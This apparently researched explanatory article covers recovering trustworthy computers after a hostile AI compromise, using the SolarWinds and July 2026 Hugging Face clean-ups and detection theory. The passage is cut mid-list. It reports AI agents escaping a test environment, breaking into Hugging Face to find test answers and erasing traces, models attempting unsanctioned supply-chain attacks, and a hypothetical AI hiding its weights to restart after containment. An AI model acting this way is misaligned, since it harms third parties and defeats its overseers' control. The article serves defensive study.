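# Restoring trustworthy computing after a hostile AI has compromised the infrastructure

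## What it means to trust a computer, and what a hostile AI changes

Restoring trustworthy computing after an attacker has had access means returning computers to a state in which their owners have good reason to rely on them. Companies routinely do this on a small scale by wiping the affected machines, reinstalling the software and changing the passwords. The job becomes much harder if the attacker was a capable AI system with wide access over a long period, because any computer might then contain a hidden change, including the ones the defenders would use to clean the others.

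Hidden tampering across a whole country or civilization is a hypothesis that nobody has observed. People study it because its elements already exist. Human attackers have planted hidden changes in software and firmware for decades, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models.

### The layers of a computer

A computer is a stack of parts, each of which works only if the parts beneath it do. The chips are at the bottom. The processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a value into memory, and all software consists of long lists of these instructions. When someone turns the computer on, the processor starts by running firmware, which is software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. The firmware on the main board prepares the memory, finds the disk and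 starts the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. The operating system (Windows or Linux, for example) then runs the applications and controls which of them may read which files. Disks, network cards and keyboards also have small processors that run their own firmware.

Some of the things a computer depends on are partly outside it. Cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers, let it prove its identity and read protected data. Network services supply the addresses of websites, the list of people who may log in, and new versions of software, which most computers install automatically.

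An antivirus program can read a file only through the operating system, which gets the contents from the disk, whose firmware fetches them from the storage chips. An attacker who controls the disk's firmware can supply a clean version of the file for inspection and a hostile one at start-up.

Each part also depends on the tools that made it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a processor runs. The compiler was itself produced by an earlier compiler, and a compiler that has been tampered with can insert hostile code that appears nowhere in the source. Chip designers also draw circuits with software and send the files to a factory run by computers. Tampering with a build machine last year could therefore still affect products that ship today.

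### Trust, implants and signatures

Security engineers call a part of a system "trusted" if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. Together these parts form the trusted computing base, and a smaller base leaves less to check. In a laptop that encrypts its disk, the base includes the processor, the firmware, the boot loader, the core of the operating system and the encryption program. A card game is outside the base as long as the operating system keeps it from accessing the encryption keys.

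An implant is a hidden, hostile change to software, firmware or hardware that keeps working after the attacker has gone. For example, an attacker could alter one line in a login program so that it accepts a second password that only the attacker knows. Changing the owner's password would not remove this implant.

Engineers rely heavily on hashes to detect such changes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used public method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Someone who downloads a program can compute its hash and compare it with the one the publisher announced.

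A digital signature adds evidence of where the file came from. The publisher combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Phones check the signature before they install an update. A valid signature doesn't show that the file is harmless, because an attacker could have stolen the key or slipped code into the file before the publisher signed it.

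Every check relies on the component that performs it, so everyone has to assume that at least one component is correct without checking it. The root of trust is the component that plays this role, and the checks on all other components start from it. In many phones, it is a small program that the manufacturer permanently builds into the processor chip and that nothing else in the phone checks. This program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on.

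### The recovery problem

After an intrusion, the defender must build a trustworthy system with tools that the attacker may have altered. The scan for implants runs on a suspect computer, and the fresh copy of the operating system comes from a disc that another computer wrote, which may also be compromised.

Recovery from an ordinary break-in depends on a known-good copy, which is a copy of software, data or hardware that the victim has specific reason to believe was never altered. The victim buys new laptops, downloads the installer again and counts on the vendor's signing key still being secret. All of this comes from outside the affected network, and the wider the intrusion, the fewer outside sources remain. If everything is suspect, defenders have to look for a starting point that they can defend with evidence, such as an old machine that stayed unplugged throughout or a program short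 enough for a person to read in full. Two tools of very different origin can also help, since an attacker would have had to alter both in matching ways.

### What changes when the intruder is an AI

Human intruders leave implants too, but they work slowly and are expensive to employ. The clearest recent measurement of what AI can do instead comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a trial of OpenAI models against a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the newer model's median successful run at 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, a million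 dollars would pay for nearly six thousand such attacks. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. As recently as April, the best model AISI had tested finished an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Conditions favored the attacker in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which reports that the model ran with its safeguards off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It is unknown how many of the runs a competent security team would have stopped.

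Attacks on real organizations look more ordinary so far. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals much the same. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, all exploiting familiar weaknesses. That increase is still small compared with the number of flaws now being found. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November, Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

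For recovery, breadth of skill may matter more than speed. People who can write firmware implants are rarely also experts in chip design and cloud accounts, so a human team has to choose which layer to attack. Many copies of one AI system could attack all of them at once. The evidence for this is partial. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes progress against embedded devices, the small computers inside equipment. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for the previous model. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". Finding a flaw in a device also takes less time than leaving an implant there that survives reinstallation and escapes notice.

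The easiest way to put implants in many computers would be a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker alters software on its way to users, so that one change reaches everyone who installs it. Models have already tried this without being told to. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, AISI published an analysis of a real incident in which a model called Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during a cyber test. Most of the summer's other escapes from testing were cruder. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

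An AI can also leave copies of itself behind. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical hostile system that splits its weights among thousands of household devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the emergency measures are ending, the program reassembles the model and starts it with a prewritten prompt. The paper acknowledges that a model scattered in this way might run very slowly and need excessive computation. Even so, a lack of suspicious activity on a network would be weak evidence that the AI was gone.

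Deleting every copy of the hostile AI would not remove its capabilities from the world either. AISI found that, on cyber tasks, recent models whose weights anyone can download match closed models released four to seven months earlier.

In the worst case, the intruder is still active during the clean-up. It could then read the defenders' messages, learn which machines they plan to check next, and reinfect the ones they have already cleaned.

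### What recovery plans assume

Gruetzemacher sets out the steps that would follow if nobody controlled an AI system any longer. The framework separates cases in which people could regain control at enormous cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. Recovery plans make sense only for the first kind. For the second, the remedy is to harden systems beforehand so that control stays recoverable.

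The first step, containment, stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power it depends on. The measures range from isolating a single facility, through shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, to an emergency power shutdown that could harm billions of people. The second step, threat neutralization, is to eliminate the AI while containment still holds. If the authorities reconnect everything before then, the AI can operate freely again. The third step is recovery. Gruetzemacher suggests that machines come back in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay in it until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

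The framework depends heavily on that verification but leaves its methods out of scope. It does name one approach that would give nearly complete confidence, replacing all the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would pay for this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Replacement would also require that the factories, and the design files they work from, had not been tampered with.

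Officials who have rehearsed a crisis of this kind lacked the means to respond at an earlier stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the American research organization RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people, including current and former senior officials, played the president's national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

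Participants in every run wanted to shut down the infected machines selectively and judged that the government had little ability to do so. They had no good list of which infrastructure to unplug first. Every group wanted backup systems that finance, food supply and health care could be reset to. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, so the people coordinating the response could not rely on their own calls and messages. They also did not think the United States had planned for any of this.

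The exercise suggests what experienced people would look for in such a crisis and fail to find. It doesn't indicate how likely the crisis is, because RAND's designers wrote the spread of the agents into the story. The backups that participants asked for also raise the recovery problem, because a backup helps only if someone can show that the AI never reached it.

### Limits that bind any attacker

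Planning a recovery makes sense only if there are limits to what a hostile AI can do. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a 2025 RAND report that argues such limits exist. They reason that any attacker, however intelligent, faces limits on computation, information and the manipulation of physical objects, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing and do not claim that the defense would be perfect.

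In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI named AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan grows more capable, they add protections. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leakage and adopt encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad. Both hold the same string of truly random bits, which is as long as the message and is used only once. If m is the message and k the key, Alice sends c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips the bits of m wherever k has a 1. For any other message m′ of the same length there is a key, k′ = c ⊕ m′, that would have produced the same c, and every key was equally likely. An encryption of "attack" is therefore equally consistent with "defend". More intelligence does not help AIvan, because c contains no information about which message of that length Alice sent.

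Few safeguards are as firm as that. Finding a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one by blind trial would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is more than any physical computer could make. But nobody has proved that no faster method exists. Even the one-time pad protects a message only while it travels between computers. An implant on Alice's machine can copy the message before she encrypts it.

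A more practical objection is that there are too many systems to harden. Stuxnet, malware built by humans, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 even though they were isolated from the internet. Power stations, hospitals, water works and cars would all need protection, which could take years, and the people who run them can be deceived. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that an AI's attempts at persuasion might fail and risk exposing it, especially where several people must approve an action together. This is a good answer for a small number of critical decisions, but it is hard to see how it could cover every pump and hospital bed.

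To begin recovery, defenders need only a few machines and tools they can vouch for, in a room they control. They can use these to rebuild the rest. Physical limits help them, because an AI that acts only through networks cannot rewrite a disc in a locked safe or the firmware of a computer that has had no power since before the attack. It would first have to get a person or a robot to the safe or the computer.

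## How compromised networks have been cleaned up: SolarWinds and Hugging Face

In past clean-ups, defenders usually got their first trustworthy machines and software from somewhere the attacker had not reached. Two examples are the clean-ups after the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In the SolarWinds case, attackers used a software update to enter American government networks. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

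### The implant on the build server

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Orion often holds passwords for the machines it monitors, which makes it a valuable target. The attackers probably got into SolarWinds in September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They chose to add hostile code on the build server, the computer that compiles the source code into the product customers install, because the company's programmers might have noticed changes to the stored source code.

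CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that helped SolarWinds investigate, analyzed the implant that the attackers left in the build system in *SUNSPOT*. The implant, also called SUNSPOT, checked every second whether the compiler was running. When the compiler was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing a second implant, SUNBURST, which would let the attackers into customers' networks. After the compiler had built the altered file into Orion, SUNSPOT put the original back.

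The attackers took care to avoid a failed build, because SolarWinds's programmers would have investigated one. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if its hash matched the version the attackers had prepared for. The attackers also wrote the inserted code so that the compiler would print no warnings. CrowdStrike found what was probably a signal for shutting SUNSPOT down cleanly. Killing it partway through could have left the source half altered.

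Source review and signature checks both missed the change. Anyone who read Orion's source code saw the genuine file, because the altered one was on disk only while a build was running. SolarWinds signed the product after compilation, so the signature was valid and covered SUNBURST too.

Compiling the same source on a second, untouched machine and comparing the outputs could have exposed the change. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce bit-for-bit identical output.

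### The emergency order

On December 13, 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian US government networks, ordered agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA's order, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, described disconnection as the only known remedy. Agencies with the right specialists had to copy the servers' memory or disks first. Turning a computer off erases its memory, along with evidence of what an intruder was running.

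The order also prohibited agencies from rejoining the Orion servers to their Windows domain until CISA gave permission. A domain is a group of computers that share one set of accounts, with logins controlled by central servers. If an infected server had rejoined, attackers could have used its membership to reach the other computers. SolarWinds, which had unknowingly shipped the implant, was preparing a fix, and agencies also needed CISA's approval before installing it.

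CISA first planned for agencies to treat every computer Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it from trusted sources, which on some networks could have meant rebuilding nearly every computer. On January 6, 2021, CISA replaced this plan with a rule that depended on evidence. Agencies that had run the affected versions now had to examine memory, disks, network traffic and cloud accounts. If SUNBURST had done no more than send its first signals to the attackers, the agency could rebuild its Orion servers with a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media. If the agency found signs of further activity, it had to keep the servers disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them. An agency that could neither examine its systems nor search them for known signs of the attackers had to assume a breach. Agencies also had to label and isolate backups of the affected versions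 so that nobody would restore the implant by accident.

The fresh copy of Orion still came from SolarWinds. The National Security Agency (NSA) examined the fixed version and verified that it no longer contained the known malicious code. CISA warned that some risk remained. The attackers' long, hidden access to the build process might have had effects that nobody had found. They had probably also learned enough about Orion to find ordinary flaws in it, which removing the implant would not fix. Agencies that went back to Orion had to formally accept this risk, block contact between the servers and the public internet, and keep the servers' logs for at least 180 days.

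### Eviction and its order

Removing Orion did not remove attackers who had already moved to other machines and to cloud accounts, in some cases with forged login tokens. In May 2021, CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* for networks with evidence of such activity. The guidance divides the work into pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction phases, and CISA insisted that agencies carry out the steps in order.

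Pre-eviction is mostly investigation. The agency works out which systems trust one another or share passwords with the Orion server, because an attacker can use those links to move between systems. It then traces which machines each exposed account logged in to. If it cannot confirm that all this activity was harmless, it must assume the attackers held the most powerful administrator account on the server. Staff also close unneeded network connections and try to keep every computer switched on so that later changes reach it.

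Defenders have to investigate before they evict the attackers because eviction is hard to hide. If the defenders remove one foothold and miss another, the attackers learn that someone has found them and can change their methods.

Eviction itself requires the network to be off the internet for three to five days. These are the main steps:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet, so that the attackers can no longer send commands to their implants.
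2. Reset the secret that the domain uses to issue login tickets, and then reset it again. The domain's servers remember the previous secret as well as the current one, so after a single reset the attackers could still make tickets with the old one.
3. Remove the implants that investigators found during pre-eviction. Staff can do this while the resets spread through the network.
4. Compare the firmware and software of network equipment with hashes from the manufacturers, reload known-good copies where possible and restart the equipment. This has to wait for the resets to finish, because a restart could interrupt them.
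5. Rebuild the computers that the attackers altered, and give administrators separate, closely controlled workstations.
6. Change all the other passwords and keys, including those for network equipment.
7. Separate the cloud accounts from the office network, repair the administrators' accounts there and then cancel every existing login.
8. Restart all servers and workstations, and verify that staff have completed each step everywhere.

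CISA explains only part of this order, but some of the other reasons are easy to infer. If an administrator types a new password into a compromised computer, the attacker gets it at once, so most password changes come after the rebuilding. Similarly, if staff cancelled cloud logins while the attackers still controlled an administrator's account, the attackers could log in again.

In the post-eviction phase, staff first tell senior leaders what they have done, what is unfinished and how much risk they think remains. The leaders then decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect. No test can prove that a network is clean. For weeks afterwards, the agency watches for signs of the attackers, who, in CISA's words, had "demonstrated extreme patience". Tightening control of administrators' accounts takes another 60 days.

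CISA's rule about which computers to rebuild looks weak against a more capable attacker. CISA advised agencies to rebuild a computer if a known hostile action had altered it. If the attackers had read its data but there was no sign of alteration, the agency might be able to keep it. This saves a lot of work, but a skilled attacker can alter a computer without leaving signs investigators know how to find.

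The check on network equipment has a similar weakness, because it relies on hashes from a manufacturer that may itself have been compromised. Hashes from SolarWinds would have matched the copies of Orion that carried SUNBURST.

### The response at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which was testing their cybersecurity skills. They had escaped their test environment and were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained passwords, keys and four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers.

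The security team cut off the agents' network access on July 13, before it knew whose they were. Several security tools had produced warnings during the intrusion, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the warnings were not ranked urgent enough and that no one connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted monitoring system eventually connected them.

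The disclosure, published on July 16, also lists the repairs. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the compromised servers. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had reached and began replacing others as a precaution. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI requested it.

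Working out what the agents had touched was a large job. Hugging Face's replay, which accompanies its technical timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 logged actions between July 9 and 13. The responders gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

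The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the logs left the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organizations have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Investigators then have to trust the model too, since a tampered one could leave events out of the timeline.

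The analysis also showed why replacing only the credentials known to be stolen is risky. The agents had encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decoding it, noze reports. A company that stopped after the simple search and replaced only the credentials it found would have left the other three quarters in use.

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to an article for SANS, a security training organization, by its former chief of research, Rob Lee. An image is a stored copy of a complete installed system, used to start new servers. The agents had scattered code from their test across the infrastructure, and investigators could not tell it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder from the operating system. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team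 reviewed, thinks rebuilding from known-good images is better than trying to reconstruct the path of an attacker that unintentionally produces large amounts of false evidence.

This rule is more cautious than CISA's. Hugging Face replaced systems because it could not tell whether they were safe, while CISA let agencies keep some computers that showed no sign of alteration. Rebuilding is also much easier for a company that can start new servers from an image than for an agency with thousands of office computers.

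However, Hugging Face had to rely on Amazon for the hardware and firmware under at least some of the servers. These ran in Amazon's cloud, where a customer gets a fresh virtual machine and Amazon maintains the layers beneath it.

### What "verified clean" rested on

Many developers build their products on files from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have spread widely. In its disclosure, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. It also said its software supply chain, meaning its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), "was verified clean".

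noze summarizes the grounds that Hugging Face gave on July 27. The agents had gained permission to change the company's source code. Reviewers looked for unauthorized changes to the code and to the automated build instructions, and found none. The published packages and container images also matched their expected hashes.

How much a matching hash proves depends on when the company recorded the expected value and whether the agents could have changed it. If Hugging Face built a package in June and recorded its hash then, a match in July is strong evidence that the package is unaltered, because the agents would have had to make a different file with the same hash. For a package built during the intrusion, a match shows only that nobody altered the file after the build. An implant like SUNSPOT could have passed both checks, because it leaves no change in the stored source and alters the build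 before anyone computes a hash. There is no sign that the agents left one. To rule it out, someone would have to repeat the builds on separate machines.

The case for the older packages therefore depends on the last clean date, the latest date before which the attacker is believed to have had no access. Based on the logs, that date is about July 9, but agents from OpenAI had used Hugging Face accounts before then. OpenAI's report says that on May 13 an agent used an exposed access token (a digital key to someone's account) to search for a file. On May 26 other agents found six more tokens and used them to set up a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July break-in.

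In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that the activity in May had gone further. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for ways in. They found no evidence that the attempt had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July incident.

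On present evidence, the July date still stands. But the probing came to light four months after it happened, and two months after Hugging Face called its supply chain clean. If the May attempt had succeeded, files and hashes from June would also have been suspect, perhaps including images the company later used to rebuild.

A gap in the logs could hide an earlier entry. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published in September from public evidence, reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists but, as noze pointed out, no independent investigation had publicly confirmed its findings as of its July 27 report.

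### Build records and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm

Many software publishers now issue build-provenance attestations, which are meant to make it harder to tamper with software between its source code and the finished package. The build service signs a statement that the file with a given hash was built from a specific version of the source code, using specific build instructions. A user can check the signature and confirm that the statement names the right project.

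In May 2026 a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through malicious packages that carried valid attestations of this kind. Anyone who checked the attestations could still have installed hostile software.

Attestations stop some attacks. If an attacker steals a programmer's password, builds a hostile package on a laptop and uploads it under the programmer's name, the package will have no attestation from the usual build service, so users who require one will reject it. But if the attacker gets hostile code into the project's source, a component that the build downloads or the build job itself, the service will run the job as usual and sign an attestation. That attestation will be valid because it covers where the package came from and not whether its code is safe.

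An attestation can also be wrong if the attacker controls the build machine. If SolarWinds had issued attestations in 2020, those attestations would have listed Orion's genuine source code, even though the compiler had read a different file.

Attestations are more useful after an attack. Defenders who discover one bad build can use them to find and withdraw everything that came from it. An independent group can also use them to repeat a build elsewhere and compare the hashes. If the build is reproducible, the comparison would expose an implant like SUNSPOT on the original server, but not hostile code in the source or in a downloaded component, because both builds would contain it.

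### What a wider compromise would take away

The defenders in 2020 and 2026 could get help from suppliers they had reason to trust. US agencies had trusted copies of Windows, hashes from equipment manufacturers and a version of Orion that the NSA had examined. Hugging Face had Amazon's hardware, a model from Z.ai and outside investigators. If a hostile AI had also compromised those suppliers, defenders could still follow the same steps, but the results would be much weaker evidence that their systems were clean. For example, if the AI had altered both a manufacturer's file and the hash on the manufacturer's website, the two would still match.

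Clean images would also be harder to find. The main intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, so an image from the week before was probably safe. The attackers had been inside SolarWinds for about fifteen months when CISA issued its order. An AI that stayed hidden for several years could have reached every backup that most organizations keep. Older copies might be clean, but they would lack recent data and years of security fixes.

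The agents at Hugging Face also had a limited goal, to get the answers to a test. An AI that wanted to keep its access would have more reason to hide implants in places that neither clean-up replaced. Reinstalling Windows, for example, leaves the firmware on the motherboard and disk unchanged.

Disconnecting also depends on outside services that still work. An agency can go offline for three to five days if its staff can still telephone one another, buy new computers and download clean software over another connection. If thousands of organizations had to disconnect at once, the companies that supply the software and computers would be among them. Organizations that finished cleaning up first would also have to choose between staying offline and reconnecting to networks where the attacker was still active.

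## Why finding implants is easier than proving a system clean

One confirmed implant proves that a computer is compromised, but a clean scan shows only that the scanner did not find what it was looking for in the places it checked. A hundred more clean scans by the same scanner would add almost no evidence that the computer is clean. This is why the SolarWinds clean-up ended with senior leaders deciding how much risk to accept.

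Proving a system clean is hard in practice because an implant beneath the scanner can feed it false data. Mathematics also limits what any detector can do.

### What no detector can do

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can correctly tell every virus from every harmless program. (A virus, for Cohen, is a program that copies itself into other programs.) Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. An attacker can then write a program, CV, that contains D and does the following:

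1. CV runs D on CV itself.
2. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing more.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything and so is not a virus. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects other programs and so is one. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers any property that depends on what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The usual proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually finish. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P silently and then opens a secret login. The login opens only if P finishes, so a perfect detector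 of secret logins could be used to determine whether any program finishes, contradicting Turing's result.

David Chess and Steve White later showed that some viruses, in theory, have no error-free detector, even if defenders have completely analyzed a sample.

These results apply to a detector that must be right about every possible program. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and defenders have several ways around the limit:

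- They can accept errors in one direction. A computer that runs only programs on an approved list will block every unlisted virus, along with a lot of harmless software.
- They can compare a file with a known-good copy. Two files either match byte for byte or they don't, and nobody has to work out what the file does. The answer is only as good as the copy and the machine that makes the comparison.
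- They can prove that one chosen program is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because developers can write the program in a way that makes a proof possible.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a machine can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits.

Detecting one known virus is often easy, and so is evading the detector. Cohen's example virus began with the line 1234567, so a scanner could reject any program that started that way. The attacker could then evade the scanner by changing the line to 123456. Cohen also described a virus that inserts random statements into each new copy so the copies look different.

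### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that a machine has a 50% chance of carrying an implant, and that a scanner detects 90% of implants and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such machines, 500 carry an implant. The scanner finds 450 of these and misses 50. It also passes the 500 clean machines, so 550 machines pass in total and 50 of those are infected. By Bayes' rule:

P(implant | clean scan) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

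Running the same scanner again would leave the figure at 9%, because it would miss the same implants. A different scanner that also caught 90% of implants, and whose misses were unrelated to those of the first, would lower it to about 1%.

The weak point in this calculation is the 90% detection rate. Testers can measure that rate only on known implants, and an attacker with a copy of the scanner can keep altering an implant until it passes. The detection rate for that implant is zero. All 1,000 machines then pass, including the 500 infected ones, so a machine that passes still has a 50% chance of being infected. If defenders think there is an even chance that the attacker tested the implant this way, the average detection rate is 45%, and a machine that passes has about a 35% chance of being infected.

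Defenders therefore learn more from a method that the attacker could not have tested against, such as a scanner written after containment on a machine that was never connected. A positive result from any scanner is conclusive as long as that scanner has no false alarms.

### Why one missed machine matters

Suppose an organization has cleaned 10,000 machines, and each has a 99.9% chance of being clean. On average, about ten would still be infected. If the machines are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. To have a 90% chance that the whole network is clean, the organization could leave no more than about one machine in 95,000 infected.

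It is often wrong to assume that machines are infected independently. If staff rebuilt every machine from the same image, and that image has a 0.1% chance of carrying an implant, then there is a 99.9% chance that no machine has the implant and a 0.1% chance that they all do. The average number of infected machines is still ten, but a fully clean network is much more likely than it would be if infections were independent. Because one bad image would infect every machine, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into checking it.

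One infected machine can reinfect others that have already been cleaned. It may hold an administrator's password, share files with other machines or distribute software updates. Cohen warned that if a system keeps running during the clean-up, a disinfected program can catch the virus again, potentially leading to "infinite tail chasing". Cohen suggested stopping some services, removing the virus faster than it spreads, or isolating and cleaning one group of users at a time.

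Checking machines one at a time has the same problem. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, describe how a machine still waiting for its check could reinfect one that has already passed, then restart from a clean copy of its own software before its turn. Both machines would pass even though one was infected. Defenders can avoid this by moving each cleaned machine to a separate network that no unchecked machine can reach.

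### Removing implants without finding them

Removing an implant doesn't always require detecting it. Cohen noted that deleting every file written after a certain date deletes any virus that arrived after that date, along with many uninfected files. This doesn't remove implants in firmware, but defenders can apply the same idea to a device's whole memory.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), did this for small devices such as wireless sensors. If a device can store exactly n bits, and it demonstrates that it is storing n bits of fresh random data, it has no room left for an implant. The basic procedure has four steps:

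1. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends n random bits, and the device writes them over all its writable memory.
2. The device sends the same bits back.
3. The verifier sends new software, which the device writes over the random data.
4. The device confirms that the software has arrived, with a hash if the connection is unreliable.

Random data cannot be compressed, so an implant that occupied 100 bytes would have to discard 800 random bits and then guess them all correctly.

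Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a version in which the device returns only a message authentication code, a kind of hash that also depends on a key. The key is the last part of the random data. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to keep everything that came before. An ordinary hash would not work, because an infected device could compute the hash as the data arrived and store none of the data.

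They tested this on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took 28 to 95 seconds more. A device could save time by computing the code over a random sample of its memory, but this weakens the guarantee. If an implant occupies 1% of the blocks, checking 512 of the 5,120 blocks would expose it about 99.4% of the time by their formula (the paper prints 99.94%), but an implant that fits in a single block would escape about 90% of the time.

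The method assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. It also assumes that the program that carries out the steps sits in read-only memory, where malware cannot change it. The sensor's processor could lock only 4 KB of memory in this way, and even the simplest version of the program took about 11 KB, though it had not been optimized for size.

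An infected device could defeat the test by passing the random data to another machine that computes the reply. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues deal with this by requesting randomly chosen blocks in many short rounds and timing each reply, so that a more distant machine cannot answer soon enough. This method gives a weaker guarantee. With 71 rounds on 8 KB of memory, a device that has erased less than 90% of it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

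None of this is ready for general use. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) made the first direct comparison by running seven protocols on three small devices. Runs took from about one second to nearly four minutes, and no protocol was best in every setting. Each run erased only 2 to 8 KB of a device's memory, so the experiment measured speed and did not clean a whole device. According to the paper, Perito and Tsudik's protocol still has no formal security proof.

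### A root of trust without secrets

Gligor and Woo wanted a similar guarantee for a complete computer, including the controllers in its disks and network cards. They call their method unconditional because it needs no secret keys or special security chips and does not assume any limit on the attacker's computing power. It doesn't need read-only memory either. The program that does the checking may itself be hostile, so the verifier measures time as well as memory:

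1. The verifier asks every device in the computer to load chosen contents, including a short checking program, and to fill the rest of its memory with known values.
2. It sends each device fresh random numbers, which fill the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on.
3. Each device uses the random numbers to compute a result from its entire memory and returns it by a deadline.
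4. The verifier accepts only if every result is correct and on time.

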